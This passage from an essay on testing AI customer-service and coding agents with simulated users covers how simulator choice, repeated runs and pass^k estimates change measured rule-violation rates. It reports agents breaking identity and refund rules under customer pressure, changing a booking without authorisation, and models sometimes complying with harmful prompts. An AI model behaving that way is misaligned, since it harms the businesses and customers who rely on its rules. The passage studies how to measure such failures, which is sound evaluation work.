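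Differences in how people and simulators write may explain why the measured rates differ. People sent messages of three words or fewer 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. They used polite expressions in 15.3% of messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Simulators also tended to put more details in each message. When something went wrong, they tended to change course politely, while a person might repeat "Wrong reservation".

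The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following their role instructions, not to greater realism. An agent can fail because its customer is difficult or incoherent, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Rewriting the simulator's prompt widened the gap between simulated and human success rates in one test. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors, and ran it on 50 scenarios. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share with emotional language also fell, from 1.3% to 0.7%, although the prompt asked for more frustration. The average gap in success rates, measured within groups of similar difficulty,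 grew from 18 to 29 points. A tester who changes the prompt should therefore expect the measured rate to change, possibly away from the human rate.

On success rates alone, the best simulators come almost as close to people as one small group of people comes to another. By the same measure, GPT-4o differed from people by 9.6 points in the main experiment, while separate groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points.

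The human figures are limited evidence about the effect of pressure, because the participants were playing a role and had no money of their own at stake. They may have pushed less than a customer with a broken grinder and a real complaint.

### Two benchmarks with small differences

Other researchers swapped simulators and concluded that the choice hardly mattered. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built 516 scenarios in which an agent has to consult its user, for instance about which of several shirts to return. A GPT-5.5 agent's success rate was 39.2% when GPT-4.1 played the user, 44.5% with GPT-5 and 41.8% with GPT-5.5. In *BizAgentBench*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 50 long scenarios, based on the work of a payments company, three times each. The success rate of their agent, Qwen3.8-27B, ranged from 30.7% to 36.0% across four user models.

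These results conflict less with those of Seshadri and colleagues than the conclusions suggest, because the two papers emphasise different measures of spread. Chen and colleagues call the simulator stable, citing a standard deviation of 2.2 points between their simulators. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that user simulation lacks robustness, citing a gap of 8.9 points between the highest and lowest results. The standard deviations are 2.2 points for Chen and colleagues and 3.5 for Seshadri and colleagues, and the gaps are 5.3 and 8.9 points. Seshadri and colleagues did find more variation, but not enough more to call one result stable and the other unstable.

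A small observed spread also doesn't prove that the true spread is small. Each rate in the BizAgentBench comparison comes from 150 runs. If those runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two simulators is about 5 points. The figures that Zhao and colleagues report could easily have come from two simulators with the same true rate or from two whose true rates differed by 5 points.

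Even so, neither benchmark shows anything like the threefold change in the Qwen violation rate, and their designs offer a likely reason.

### When the simulator matters most

The simulated user has a large influence on the outcome in these two benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues made the simulated user refuse to answer, GPT-5.5 completed only 12.8% of the scenarios. When they gave the agent all the user's knowledge at the start, it completed 78.1%. In BizAgentBench, giving another agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all the customer's information in the opening request raised its success rate from 43.3% to 70.0%.

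Both benchmarks restrict what the simulator can decide. In AppWorld-UL, the simulator has a fixed list of questions and answers. It decides whether the agent's question matches an entry, then gives the listed answer in its own words or, if nothing matches, deflects. It speaks only when the agent sends a message, so it can't steer the conversation. Chen and colleagues checked 312 of its replies by hand and found four errors. BizAgentBench's simulated customer does more, such as approving payments, but follows fixed rules about when to disclose facts and how to take turns. Under such rules, different models behave in much the same way.

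The choice of simulator matters most when the outcome depends on what the user does and the simulator is free to decide what that is. Both conditions held in the retail and airline scenarios that Jain and Sandhu used, where the agent's success rate varied across the seven simulators by 30 points in retail and 28 in airline. In their banking scenarios, the rate stayed between 41.2% and 45.8%. The simulators had the same freedom there, but the agent had to find the right rules among hundreds of documents and make several correct changes, and a different simulated user could do little to help with that.

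A stable success rate doesn't show that the violation rate from the same scenarios is also stable. In the stable banking results, GPT-5.5's success rate barely changed across seven different customers. Lim and colleagues used the same benchmark's 97 banking scenarios, and Qwen3.5-Flash's violations of the identity rule fell by two-thirds when they changed the customer. The agents and set-ups differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But a customer who is slow to identify herself may greatly affect whether the agent breaks the rule, even if she has little effect on whether it eventually completes the job.

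The same fault in a simulated customer can make one agent look incompetent and another look safe. When the customer abandons her goal, the success rate falls in τ-bench, while the violation rate falls in the refund test.

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varies the human's involvement across five levels, from an agent that works alone to a person who is involved throughout. In one airline scenario, the agent working alone kept a customer in business class when she wanted economy, and changed the booking without authorisation. When it worked with her as an equal partner, it booked the right cabin and got her approval first. Across the benchmark, equal partnership raised the task score by up to 36.7 points. The levels also change the agent's instructions, so the user doesn't account for the whole gain, but the example shows how a tester's choice of user role can determine whether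 a violation occurs.

At the other extreme, software can prevent violations whatever the user says. Lim and colleagues tested a version of their bank agent in which a program blocked any change before a successful identity check. None of its 467 changes broke the rule. They used only one simulator, but the block would work the same way with any other.

The refund test is sensitive to the choice of simulator because the customer's insistence is what leads to violations. Giving the customer a fixed list of answers, as in AppWorld-UL, would make the violation rate more stable by removing most of the pressure the test is supposed to apply.

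### Rates, rankings and effects

People draw three kinds of conclusion from these tests, and a change of simulator threatens each in a different way.

Any shift in the violation probability most affects claims about the absolute rate, such as "the assistant breaks the refund rule in 10% of conversations", because it changes that rate directly. Without evidence about how real customers behave, the tester can't say how large the shift is.

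A claim that one agent is safer than another can still hold if changing the simulator shifts both agents' violation rates by about the same amount. Supporting such a claim requires at least testing both agents with the same simulator. In the original experiments by Lim and colleagues, Qwen3.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were tested with different simulators and looked almost equally unsafe without skill files, at 32.0% and 34.7%. With the same simulator, the rates were 10.4% and 41.7%.

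Testing two assistants with the same simulator doesn't guarantee that they are ranked correctly, though. The flat assistant from the earlier example breaks the refund rule 20% of the time at every level of pressure. With the milder simulator, the original assistant has a rate of about 10% and looks twice as safe. With a harsh simulator that applies high pressure in 60% of runs, as the complaints-line customers do, the original's rate is about 45%, and the flat assistant looks more than twice as safe. Each comparison is fair in that both assistants faced the same simulator, but the two comparisons lead to opposite recommendations.

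There is little evidence on how often different agents' violation rates move together when the simulator changes. Seshadri and colleagues, Jain and Sandhu, Chen and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues each tested a single agent with different simulators. Their results can show that the agent's rate changed, but not whether another agent's rate would have changed with it.

The last kind of claim concerns a change to one agent, such as "skill files reduce violations". This claim held for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose violation rate fell by 23 points with one simulator and 26 with the other. For Qwen3.5-Flash, the rate fell by 21 points with one simulator but rose by 1 point with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Skill files can prevent only violations that would otherwise occur, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro elicited few in that setting.

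The refund test has the same property. Suppose extra training halves the assistant's violation probability under high pressure, from 0.65 to 0.325. The overall rate then falls by 6.5 percentage points with the original mix, 19.5 with the harsh simulator, and only 1.6 with the milder one, although the training is equally good in all three cases. A test of ordinary size would miss a change of 1.6 points, so a team that used only the milder simulator might well conclude that the training had no effect and abandon it.

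### When a simulator favours one agent

A simulator can distort the ranking of agents if it makes the test easier for one agent than for another. Testers often choose a simulator by its score on some measure of quality, but that score may not reflect this bias at all.

Jain and Sandhu's score is the share of conversations in which the simulator follows all its instructions. Zhou and colleagues' score combines measures of how closely the simulator matches people in its behaviour, its effect on success and its ratings of the agent. Both scores describe the simulator alone, and in the main experiments each comes from conversations with a single agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the ranking of five simulators stayed largely the same. This supports their ranking, but it doesn't show whether any of the five gave one agent an advantage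 over the other.

A simulator's high obedience score can hide a bias in the comparison between assistants. Suppose two assistants would each break the refund rule in 20% of conversations with a perfectly obedient simulator. The simulator actually used follows its instructions in 90% of conversations with each assistant and gives up early in the other 10%, before any violation. With the first assistant, it gives up in conversations that would have reached high pressure, where the violation rate is 65%. This removes 0.10 × 0.65, or 6.5 points, and leaves a rate of 13.5%. With the second, it gives up in conversations that would have stayed calm, where the violation rate is 2%, so it removes only 0.2 points and leaves 19.8%. The first assistant now looks clearly safer, even though the simulator scores 90% with both.

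Something like this could happen if the first assistant's long apologies led the simulator to treat the matter as closed. It is also a worry when the same model plays both the agent and the user. The available figures show no clear sign of that. As the agent, GPT-4o did better with two other simulators than with itself, and GPT-5.5 did better with GPT-5 than with itself. But each comparison included only one agent, so it can't distinguish a simulator that is easy for every agent from one that favours a particular agent.

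To detect favouritism, testers have to run at least two agents with at least two simulators, or with one simulator and a group of people, and check whether the gap between the agents' violation rates depends on who plays the user. This takes many runs because the change in the gap combines the noise of four separate rates. With violation rates around 20% and 100 independent runs for each combination, the standard error of that change is 8 points, which is larger than the 6.3 points of favouritism in the example.

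## What a single run per scenario hides

Lim and colleagues ran each of their bank scenarios once per set-up, and Jain and Sandhu ran each of theirs once per simulator. Most researchers who test agents do the same, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). One run per scenario can give a fair estimate of the suite rate, but it gives very little information about any single scenario. This matters because a team deciding what to repair reads the verdicts scenario by scenario.

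### Twenty scenarios, tested twice

Suppose the shop has 20 refund scenarios, and its assistant has a violation probability of 0.20 in each. A round, meaning one run of every scenario, contains 4 violations on average. The variance of the number of violations per round is 20 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 3.2, so the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1.8. About one round in five contains two or fewer violations, and about one in five contains six or more.

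The team now edits the assistant's instructions and runs a second round. Suppose the edit has no effect. A scenario's verdict changes if exactly one of its two runs contains a violation, which has a probability of 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.32. Out of 20 scenarios, 6.4 change on average, half from violation to pass and half from pass to violation. Anyone comparing the two rounds would see about three apparent fixes and three apparent regressions, and could probably think of a reason for each.

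If the team re-runs only the four failed scenarios to save money, the useless edit looks even better. Each has an 80% chance of passing the second time, so about three appear to be fixed. Re-running the other 16 would reveal the mistake, because about three of those would now contain a violation.

Real scenarios won't all have the same violation probability. The table compares three suites that share a suite rate of 20%.

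| Violation probabilities of the 20 scenarios | Average violations per round | Standard deviation | Average number of verdicts that change between two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.20 | 4 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Ten at 0 and ten at 0.40 | 4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Sixteen at 0 and four at 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

All three suites can produce a round with four violations, but the assistant needs different repairs in each case. If four scenarios fail every time, the assistant has specific faults, and the team can find them by reading four transcripts. If every scenario fails a fifth of the time, the assistant has a general weakness that happened to appear in those four transcripts in that round.

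The tester also cannot calculate from one round how much the violation rate would differ in a second. For 4 violations in 20 runs, the usual formula gives a standard error of 8.9 percentage points. This correctly measures how much the rate on these 20 scenarios would vary between rounds only if they all have the same violation probability. If four scenarios always fail and the other 16 never do, the correct value is zero.

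Running each scenario once is a reasonable way to estimate the suite rate. In all three suites, the average result of a round equals the true suite rate, and the money saved on repeats can pay for more scenarios. Bjarnason and colleagues call single-run testing "methodologically unsound", which goes too far for a tester who needs only that rate. Their objection is much stronger when somebody uses the same data to identify which scenarios fail, or to compare two versions of an agent whose rates differ by a few points.

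### How much repeated coding runs disagree

We need measurements to tell which of the three suites real tests resemble. Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check the agent's repair. They combined three open models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop) and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 set-ups attempted every problem ten times, making 60,000 runs in total.

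The best and worst of a set-up's ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one set-up, the model Qwen3-32B solved 21.4% of the problems in its worst round and 26.4% in its best. Such gaps tend to widen with more rounds, so the standard deviation is a better measure of the variation. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across set-ups, with a median of 1.5. At the median, the difference between two single rounds of the same agent has a standard deviation of about 2 points (1.5 × √2). Bjarnason and colleagues warn that published improvements of 2 to 3 points may therefore be noise.

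These figures are small because the benchmark has 500 problems. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so a suite of 20 problems with the same mix of difficulty would have a standard deviation five times as large, or about 7.5 points.

The problems also differed greatly in how likely they were to be solved. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of them on average with one of the scaffolds. If every problem had the same 34.4% chance, the solve rate would have had a standard deviation of 2.1 points across rounds, but the observed value was 1.5. This agent therefore falls between the extremes in the table. It nearly always or nearly never solves many of the problems, while its success on others depends on chance.

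Setting the temperature to 0 should in theory make a model choose the same words every time, but the way servers divide up and batch their calculations causes small rounding differences that are sometimes enough to change a word. The standard deviation was no smaller at temperature 0 in any of the six combinations of model and scaffold. The setting also affected performance. With the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. A tester who chooses temperature 0 to make results repeatable may therefore gain little repeatability, and may measure an agent that performs differently from the one in use.

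Early differences between runs tend to last, as with the simulated customer's opening message. With DeepSWE-preview and the simpler scaffold, two runs of the same problem typically first differed at the 5th token (a word or part of a word), or at the 56th when the temperature was 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical. The run that continued with "Let me search" looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, which broke the program. The run that continued with "Let me check" searched the whole directory, read the code more carefully and solved the problem.

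None of these runs included a simulated user, so all the variation came from the agent and the software around it. The runs show that verdicts can change even without differences in user behavior, but they don't show how much variation a simulated user adds.

A simulated customer probably makes verdicts less stable. An assistant might always refuse a late refund unless the customer claims that a colleague promised her one, in which case it always pays. Its verdict would be the same every time with a fixed script, but if a simulator invents such a promise in a fifth of its runs, the assistant has a violation probability of 0.20, and about a third of its scenarios would change verdict between two rounds.

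### Two tests with simulated users

*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) compared two nearly identical tests of a coding agent. The agent worked through 50 web development projects, each a sequence of 20 tasks, and had two attempts at each task. In one test, a simulated developer examined the program after a failed first attempt and told the agent what was wrong. Because the developer stepped in only after a first attempt had failed, Yang and colleagues reasoned that any difference in first-attempt results must be noise. At temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed at the first attempt in only one of the two tests. In a second pair of tests, with a different coding model, the figure was 12.7%.

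This reasoning does not account for how the tasks depend on each other. If the agent fails a task twice, the project ends and all later tasks count as failures. A rescue by the simulated developer therefore gives the agent a first attempt at tasks it would otherwise never have reached. Yang and colleagues describe a project in which one rescue let the agent reach eight more tasks. The simulated developer's help probably caused some of the 113 changes.

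The share of changes must, however, be higher than 11.5% among the tasks the agent attempted. In the test without help, it never attempted about two-thirds of the tasks because an earlier failure had ended the project. Tasks that it reached in neither test count as failures in both, so their results can't change.

Projects in which the simulated developer was switched off give cleaner evidence. In five projects that combined a website with its server, the share of tasks solved within two attempts fell from 38% to 17% between the two tests, although neither included help. The stopping rule explains part of the fall, because a project can lose all its remaining tasks after one early failure. The same would happen in a customer service test that skipped later scenarios after a violation, so testers should let each scenario start afresh.

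*AgentLens* is closer to the refund test, because a simulated user takes part in every run. Each of its 16 coding scenarios appears once with a relaxed user and once with a mildly frustrated, sometimes impolite one. Of the 16 combinations that gave mixed results over five runs, 12 had more than one failure:

| Passes in five runs | Combinations of scenario and persona |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
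| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

On average, 8.2 of the 32 verdicts, or about a quarter, differ between any two of the five rounds. The benchmark's overall score, an average of six quality measures, hardly varied, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. *AgentLens* interprets this low variation as a sign that the small benchmark is stable. That is reasonable for the overall score, but a developer who used one round to decide which scenarios needed work would get a noticeably different list from another round.

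Both the simulated user and the agent can vary by chance across the five rounds, and the results don't show how much of the variation comes from each. They also measure whether the agent completed its coding task, not whether it broke a rule. Even the frustrated user never pushes for something forbidden, so the figure of about a quarter may not apply to tests where the user does.

### Safety verdicts and majority votes

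Refusing a harmful request is more like following a rule than repairing software is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models and collected 20 answers to each, five at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts had answers with different labels.

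Larsen then asked how often fewer answers would give the same label as the majority of all 20. A single answer matched it 92.4% of the time, a majority of three 95.0%, and a majority of ten 97.8%. He recommends at least three answers per prompt.

The 92.4% is an average, and the rate varies widely between prompts. If a model refuses a prompt all 20 times, a single answer always matches the majority. If it refuses 11 times and complies 9 times, a single answer matches the majority only 55% of the time.

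A majority is also a poor standard for safety. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request in 2 of 20 answers. The majority label is "refusal", and a single answer agrees with it nine times out of ten. Collecting more answers makes that label more certain, but the label still hides the cases where the model complied. For the refund assistant, a majority rule would mark every scenario with a violation probability below 50% as free of violations. Testers who repeat a scenario should keep the count of violations instead of reducing it to one verdict.

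The 20 answers also mix four temperatures, so they aren't repeats of one set-up. For Llama 3.1 8B, 9.5% of prompts had mixed labels at temperature 0 and 19.6% at temperature 1. The judge adds uncertainty too. Larsen had a second model label 35,040 of the answers, and it agreed with the first judge on 89% of them. Some of the model's apparent instability may therefore come from the judge, particularly for answers on the border between refusal and partial help.

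Each test was a single prompt without a simulated user, and the models have only 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. The results show only that refusals can vary from sample to sample even when the request is fixed. They don't measure how often a larger model would change its decision in a long conversation with an insistent customer.

Some safety verdicts are very stable. In Singapore's test of the late laptop, each of the three models got the same verdict in all ten runs. A single run per model would have given the same verdicts, but it could not have shown that they were stable.

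### The chance of at least one violation in several runs

Testers have two standard ways to summarise repeated runs. *Pass@k*, which comes from work on code generation, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs passes. *Pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the probability that all *k* runs pass. For *k* = 1, both equal the ordinary pass rate. As *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless a scenario always passes or always fails.

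Pass^k is the useful measure for rule-breaking. One minus pass^k is the probability of at least one violation in *k* runs. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several times and keep the version that works, but it is the wrong measure here because an assistant's refusal in a later conversation doesn't recover the money it paid out in an earlier one.

To estimate these probabilities, the tester runs a scenario *n* times and counts the passes, *c*. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The estimates are

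pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The pass^k estimate is the share of all possible selections of *k* runs in which every run passed. If fewer than *k* runs passed, the estimate is zero. Both estimators are unbiased, so their average over many repetitions of the whole experiment approaches the true value. For a suite, the tester averages the estimates across scenarios.

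In the grinder scenario, three of the ten runs contained a violation. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten runs. Both runs passed in 21 of these pairs, and both contained a violation in 3. Pass^2 is therefore 21/45, or 47%, and the estimated chance of at least one violation in two conversations is 53%. Pass@2 is 42/45, or 93%.

The 53% figure is the chance that at least one of two such customers gets a late refund. It is also the chance that one customer gets it in two tries, if her attempts are independent. A real customer who had learned which argument nearly worked would probably have a better chance.

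With real results, the two measures can support different conclusions about the same change. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* applies them to Thinkingbox, a benchmark with 507 scenarios from five business areas, such as retail and bank support. It compares Qwen3.8-27B before and after additional training. Averaged over the five areas, the pass rate rose from about 52% to 61%. But the difference in pass@5 was no longer statistically significant. The two versions had almost the same pass@20, while pass^k improved more noticeably.

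Training probably made the model more consistent at tasks it could already complete sometimes, without enabling it to complete many new ones. Someone who looked only at pass@20 would have concluded that the training achieved almost nothing.

Thinkingbox also shows how noisy scenario-by-scenario comparisons remain after many repeats. The model must have attempted each scenario at least 20 times, since pass@20 can't be estimated from fewer runs. After training, the observed pass rate was higher in 291 scenarios, lower in 126 and unchanged in 90. The 95% interval of the difference excluded zero for only 164 of the 417 changes. That number is probably too high, because the intervals came from a simple approximation that makes them too narrow when a pass rate is close to 0% or 100%. With one run per scenario, no individual change could have been distinguished from chance.

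### Eight passes in ten

In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) explain pass^k with the example of an agent that passes eight of ten runs. They write that this agent sounds ready for use but its pass^8 is 2.2%, so there is only a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience.

The example presents an estimate from ten runs as if it were the agent's true reliability. Its arithmetic is right, since there are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten and only one contains all eight passes, which gives 1 in 45, or about 2.2%. But if the agent really passes 80% of the time, the chance of eight passes in a row is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

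The power formula also has a fault. The table gives both estimates for an agent with a true pass probability of 0.80, along with the chance of each result.

| Passes in ten runs | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Observed pass rate to the eighth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 27% | 20.0% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
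| Average over all results | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The unbiased estimator is correct on average, but with ten runs the only estimate it can produce near 16.8% is 20.0%, which requires nine passes. Its standard error is about 30 percentage points, which makes it almost useless for one scenario.

The power formula is exact when the observed rate is exact, but in this example its estimate of the chance of no violations in eight runs is on average 12 points too high. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* attributes this to the curve of the power function, on which an observed rate that is too high raises the result by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. The formula therefore makes an agent look safer than it is, putting the average chance of at least one violation at 71% when the true value is 83%.

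Both problems shrink when *k* is much smaller than the number of runs. For pass^2 from ten runs, the power formula is too high by only 1.6 points, and the unbiased estimate varies far less. Averaging over many scenarios also makes the unbiased estimate more reliable, since its errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't remove the power formula's bias, because those errors tend in the same direction.

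The instability matters in Agarwal and colleagues' own results. They tested a payments company's customer service agent with a simulated customer given one of four personas, such as anxious or aggressive. They ran each of 19 combinations of task and persona 16 times. In 12 combinations the agent always reached the goal, so pass^8 was 1.00. A single failure in 16 runs lowers the estimate to 0.50, and a second lowers it to 0.23. They present these drops as reliability gaps that a single run would hide.

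Only 10 of the 304 runs failed, all in three of the five tasks, which account for 11 combinations. If the agent were equally likely to fail in all 11, whatever the persona, chance alone would give about four combinations with no failures, four with one, and two or three with two or more. The actual numbers were four, four and three. So a pass^8 of 0.23 for the aggressive customer and 1.00 for the impatient one is no evidence that one persona is harder to serve than the other. The differences between tasks are better supported, since the other two tasks had no failures in 128 runs.

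### The same average, a different pass^5

Another mistake is to calculate pass^k from the suite rate. The three suites of 20 scenarios from the start of the section all have an average violation probability of 0.20, but their pass^5 values differ widely.

| Violation probabilities of the 20 scenarios | Pass^5 | Average number of scenarios with at least one violation in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.20 | 0.8⁵ = 0.328 | 13.4 |
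| Ten at 0 and ten at 0.40 | (1 + 0.6⁵) / 2 = 0.539 | 9.2 |
| Sixteen at 0 and four at 1 | 16/20 = 0.800 | 4 |

If all the scenarios are equally risky, the suite's pass rate of 0.80 implies that pass^5, the chance that a scenario passes all five runs, is 0.80^5, or 0.328. If their risks differ, pass^5 is higher.

With real agents, raising the average pass rate to the fifth power can greatly underestimate pass^5, the probability of passing all five runs. In *AgentLens*, the average pass rate over the five rounds was 72.5%, which would give a pass^5 of 20%. But 15 of the 32 combinations passed all five times, so the correct estimate is 47%. DeepSWE-preview's average of 34.4% on the coding problems would give a pass^5 of 0.5%, while Bjarnason and colleagues found 15.5%.

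This error overstates the chance of a violation, whereas applying the power formula to each scenario understates it. In practice the two errors won't cancel exactly, because one depends on how much the scenarios differ and the other on how many runs each scenario had.

A higher pass^5 doesn't necessarily mean fewer violations. If the shop's customers are spread evenly over the 20 scenarios, the assistant pays out a late refund in one conversation out of five in all three suites. In the suite with a pass^5 of 0.800, all of these refunds come from four situations, and the shop could fix how the assistant handles them or hand them over to human staff, whereas in the suite with 0.328 any customer might get a late refund.

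A tester with one run per scenario can't calculate pass^5 correctly, because that takes at least five runs of each scenario. The only shortcut is to raise the suite's pass rate to the fifth power, which assumes that every scenario is equally likely to pass, and a single round can't test that assumption.

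## How many runs are needed, and how to divide them among scenarios

A team that can run 100 conversations with its refund assistant could test 100 scenarios once each or 20 scenarios five times each. Both plans give a violation rate for the suite, but the rates have different errors and support different claims. To choose between the plans, the team needs to know how differences between scenarios combine with random variation between runs of the same scenario.

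### The variance of a suite rate

Suppose a tester runs each of the *M* scenarios in a suite *n* times, and the scenarios are a random sample from a wider population, such as all the late-refund requests the shop might receive.

If a scenario has violation probability *p*, its observed rate over *n* runs varies around *p* with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The within-scenario variance, *W*, is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the population of scenarios. It contributes *W*/*n* to the variance of a typical scenario's observed rate.

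Chance also affects which scenario is tested, because the tester could have drawn an easier or harder one. The between-scenario variance, *B*, is the variance of *p* from one scenario to another. The variance from drawing the scenario adds to the variance from running it, so the observed rate of a randomly drawn scenario has a variance of *B* + *W*/*n*.

The suite rate is the average of *M* such rates. Averaging *M* independent quantities divides the variance by *M*, which gives

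variance of the suite rate = (*B* + *W*/*n*) / *M*

The standard error is the square root of this. Adding scenarios reduces both parts, while adding runs per scenario reduces only the second.

Miller published this decomposition in 2024 for benchmarks of questions and answers. In his example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, so that *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. His advice is to repeat until *W*/*n* is small compared with *B*, and then stop. (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the names "data noise" and "prediction noise" for the two parts.)

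In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu derive the same formula for agents and show what goes wrong without it. They simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 0.073. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct value, and a 95% interval of 43% to 53% instead of 34% to 63%. The error gets worse with more runs per task. With 100 runs per task, the incorrect standard error falls to about 0.011, while the correct one stays near 0.07 because there are still only 20 tasks.

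The figure of 0.025 is also wrong for someone who cares only about those 20 tasks. It is too large, because random variation in the runs alone gives a standard error of 0.020.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found both errors in real data. They had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. Pooling all of a model's runs typically gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about the 99 tested. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

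All of this assumes that the scenarios are drawn at random, which Milletarì and Kundu acknowledge is not true of real benchmarks. If a team brainstormed the scenarios, the formula at best describes how much the violation rate would change if the same team brainstormed a new list.

### Dividing 100 runs

One of the suites in the previous section had a violation probability of 0 in half its scenarios and 0.40 in the other half. Every scenario's probability is 0.20 away from the average, so *B* is 0.20², or 0.04. *W* is the average of 0 and 0.24 (0.40 × 0.60), or 0.12. The two add up to 0.16, the variance of a single run at a rate of 20%.

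If the shop's population of scenarios looks like this, 100 runs give the following standard errors:

| Scenarios × runs of each | Suite rate, for new scenarios | Suite rate, for these scenarios only | Rate of one scenario at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.49 |
| 50 × 2 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| 20 × 5 | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.22 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.15 |

For a claim about new scenarios, 100 scenarios run once are clearly better than 20 run five times. The 100 single runs give a standard error of 0.040. To match that with five runs per scenario, the team would need 40 scenarios, for a total of 200 runs.

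For a claim about the scenarios in the suite and no others, *B* drops out, and the variance is *W*/(*nM*). Only the total number of runs matters, so every plan gives 0.035. (The plans do describe different suites, and a rate for 20 scenarios is a smaller piece of knowledge than a rate for 100.)

For a claim about one scenario, such as "the assistant gives in when the customer mentions her bank", only repeated runs of that scenario reduce the standard error. Even with ten runs, it is 15 percentage points.

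Whether a tester should repeat scenarios depends on the purpose of the test. A regulator who wants to know how often an assistant breaks its rules across a broad range of customers should spend the budget on new scenarios, while an engineer who has to fix the assistant needs repeated runs of the same scenarios.

Repeated runs are also needed to estimate the standard error for the fixed suite, because that requires *W* on its own, which a single round can't provide, as the previous section showed. With one run per scenario, the usual formula still gives the right standard error for new scenarios (0.040 here), because the spread of single verdicts includes both differences between scenarios and variation between runs of the same scenario.

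In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in which testers run every task once and then repeat a random subset. They replayed recorded results for 880 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, with a budget of 1,100 runs, so 220 tasks got a second run. Since two runs of a scenario disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), half the share of disagreeing pairs estimates *W*. If the pairs mostly agree, the tester can justify a narrower interval. In 15 of 16 model set-ups, the intervals were narrower on average than those from drawing 1,100 runs at random, with a median reduction of 31%. The intervals' guarantee covers the average of five planned runs per task, so it doesn't extend to new tasks or to the model's long-run rate.

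For the shop, this would mean running 80 scenarios once and 20 of them a second time. The standard error would rise only from 0.040 to 0.043 for new scenarios, and would be 0.036 for the fixed suite. In return, the team should get about five disagreements among the 20 pairs of runs, enough for a rough estimate of *W* (0.12, give or take 0.05). The team has to pick the 20 scenarios at random before seeing any verdicts, because picking those that failed would make the assistant look more erratic than it is.

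### When scenarios cost more than runs

The comparison above leaves out the work of creating new scenarios. Somebody has to write each one, set up its database and check that its criterion for violation works, while another run of an existing scenario takes only computing time.

Let a scenario cost *s* to write and a run cost *r*, so that the whole test costs *M*(*s* + *nr*). Multiplying this by the variance of the suite rate gives (*B* + *W*/*n*)(*s* + *nr*), from which *M* has dropped out. The product is smallest when

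*n* = √( (*W*/*B*) × (*s*/*r*) )

Zhou, Wen and colleagues give this formula for the best number of repeats. In the refund example *W*/*B* is 3, and if writing a scenario costs as much as 12 runs, the best number is √36, or 6. The table shows what a budget worth 360 runs would buy:

| Runs of each scenario | Scenarios the team can afford | Standard error for new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 0.077 |
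| 3 | 24 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.055 |
| 12 | 15 | 0.058 |

Using half or twice the best number of runs per scenario makes little difference, so the team doesn't need precise costs. Running each scenario only once is wasteful here, though it was the best plan when scenarios were free.

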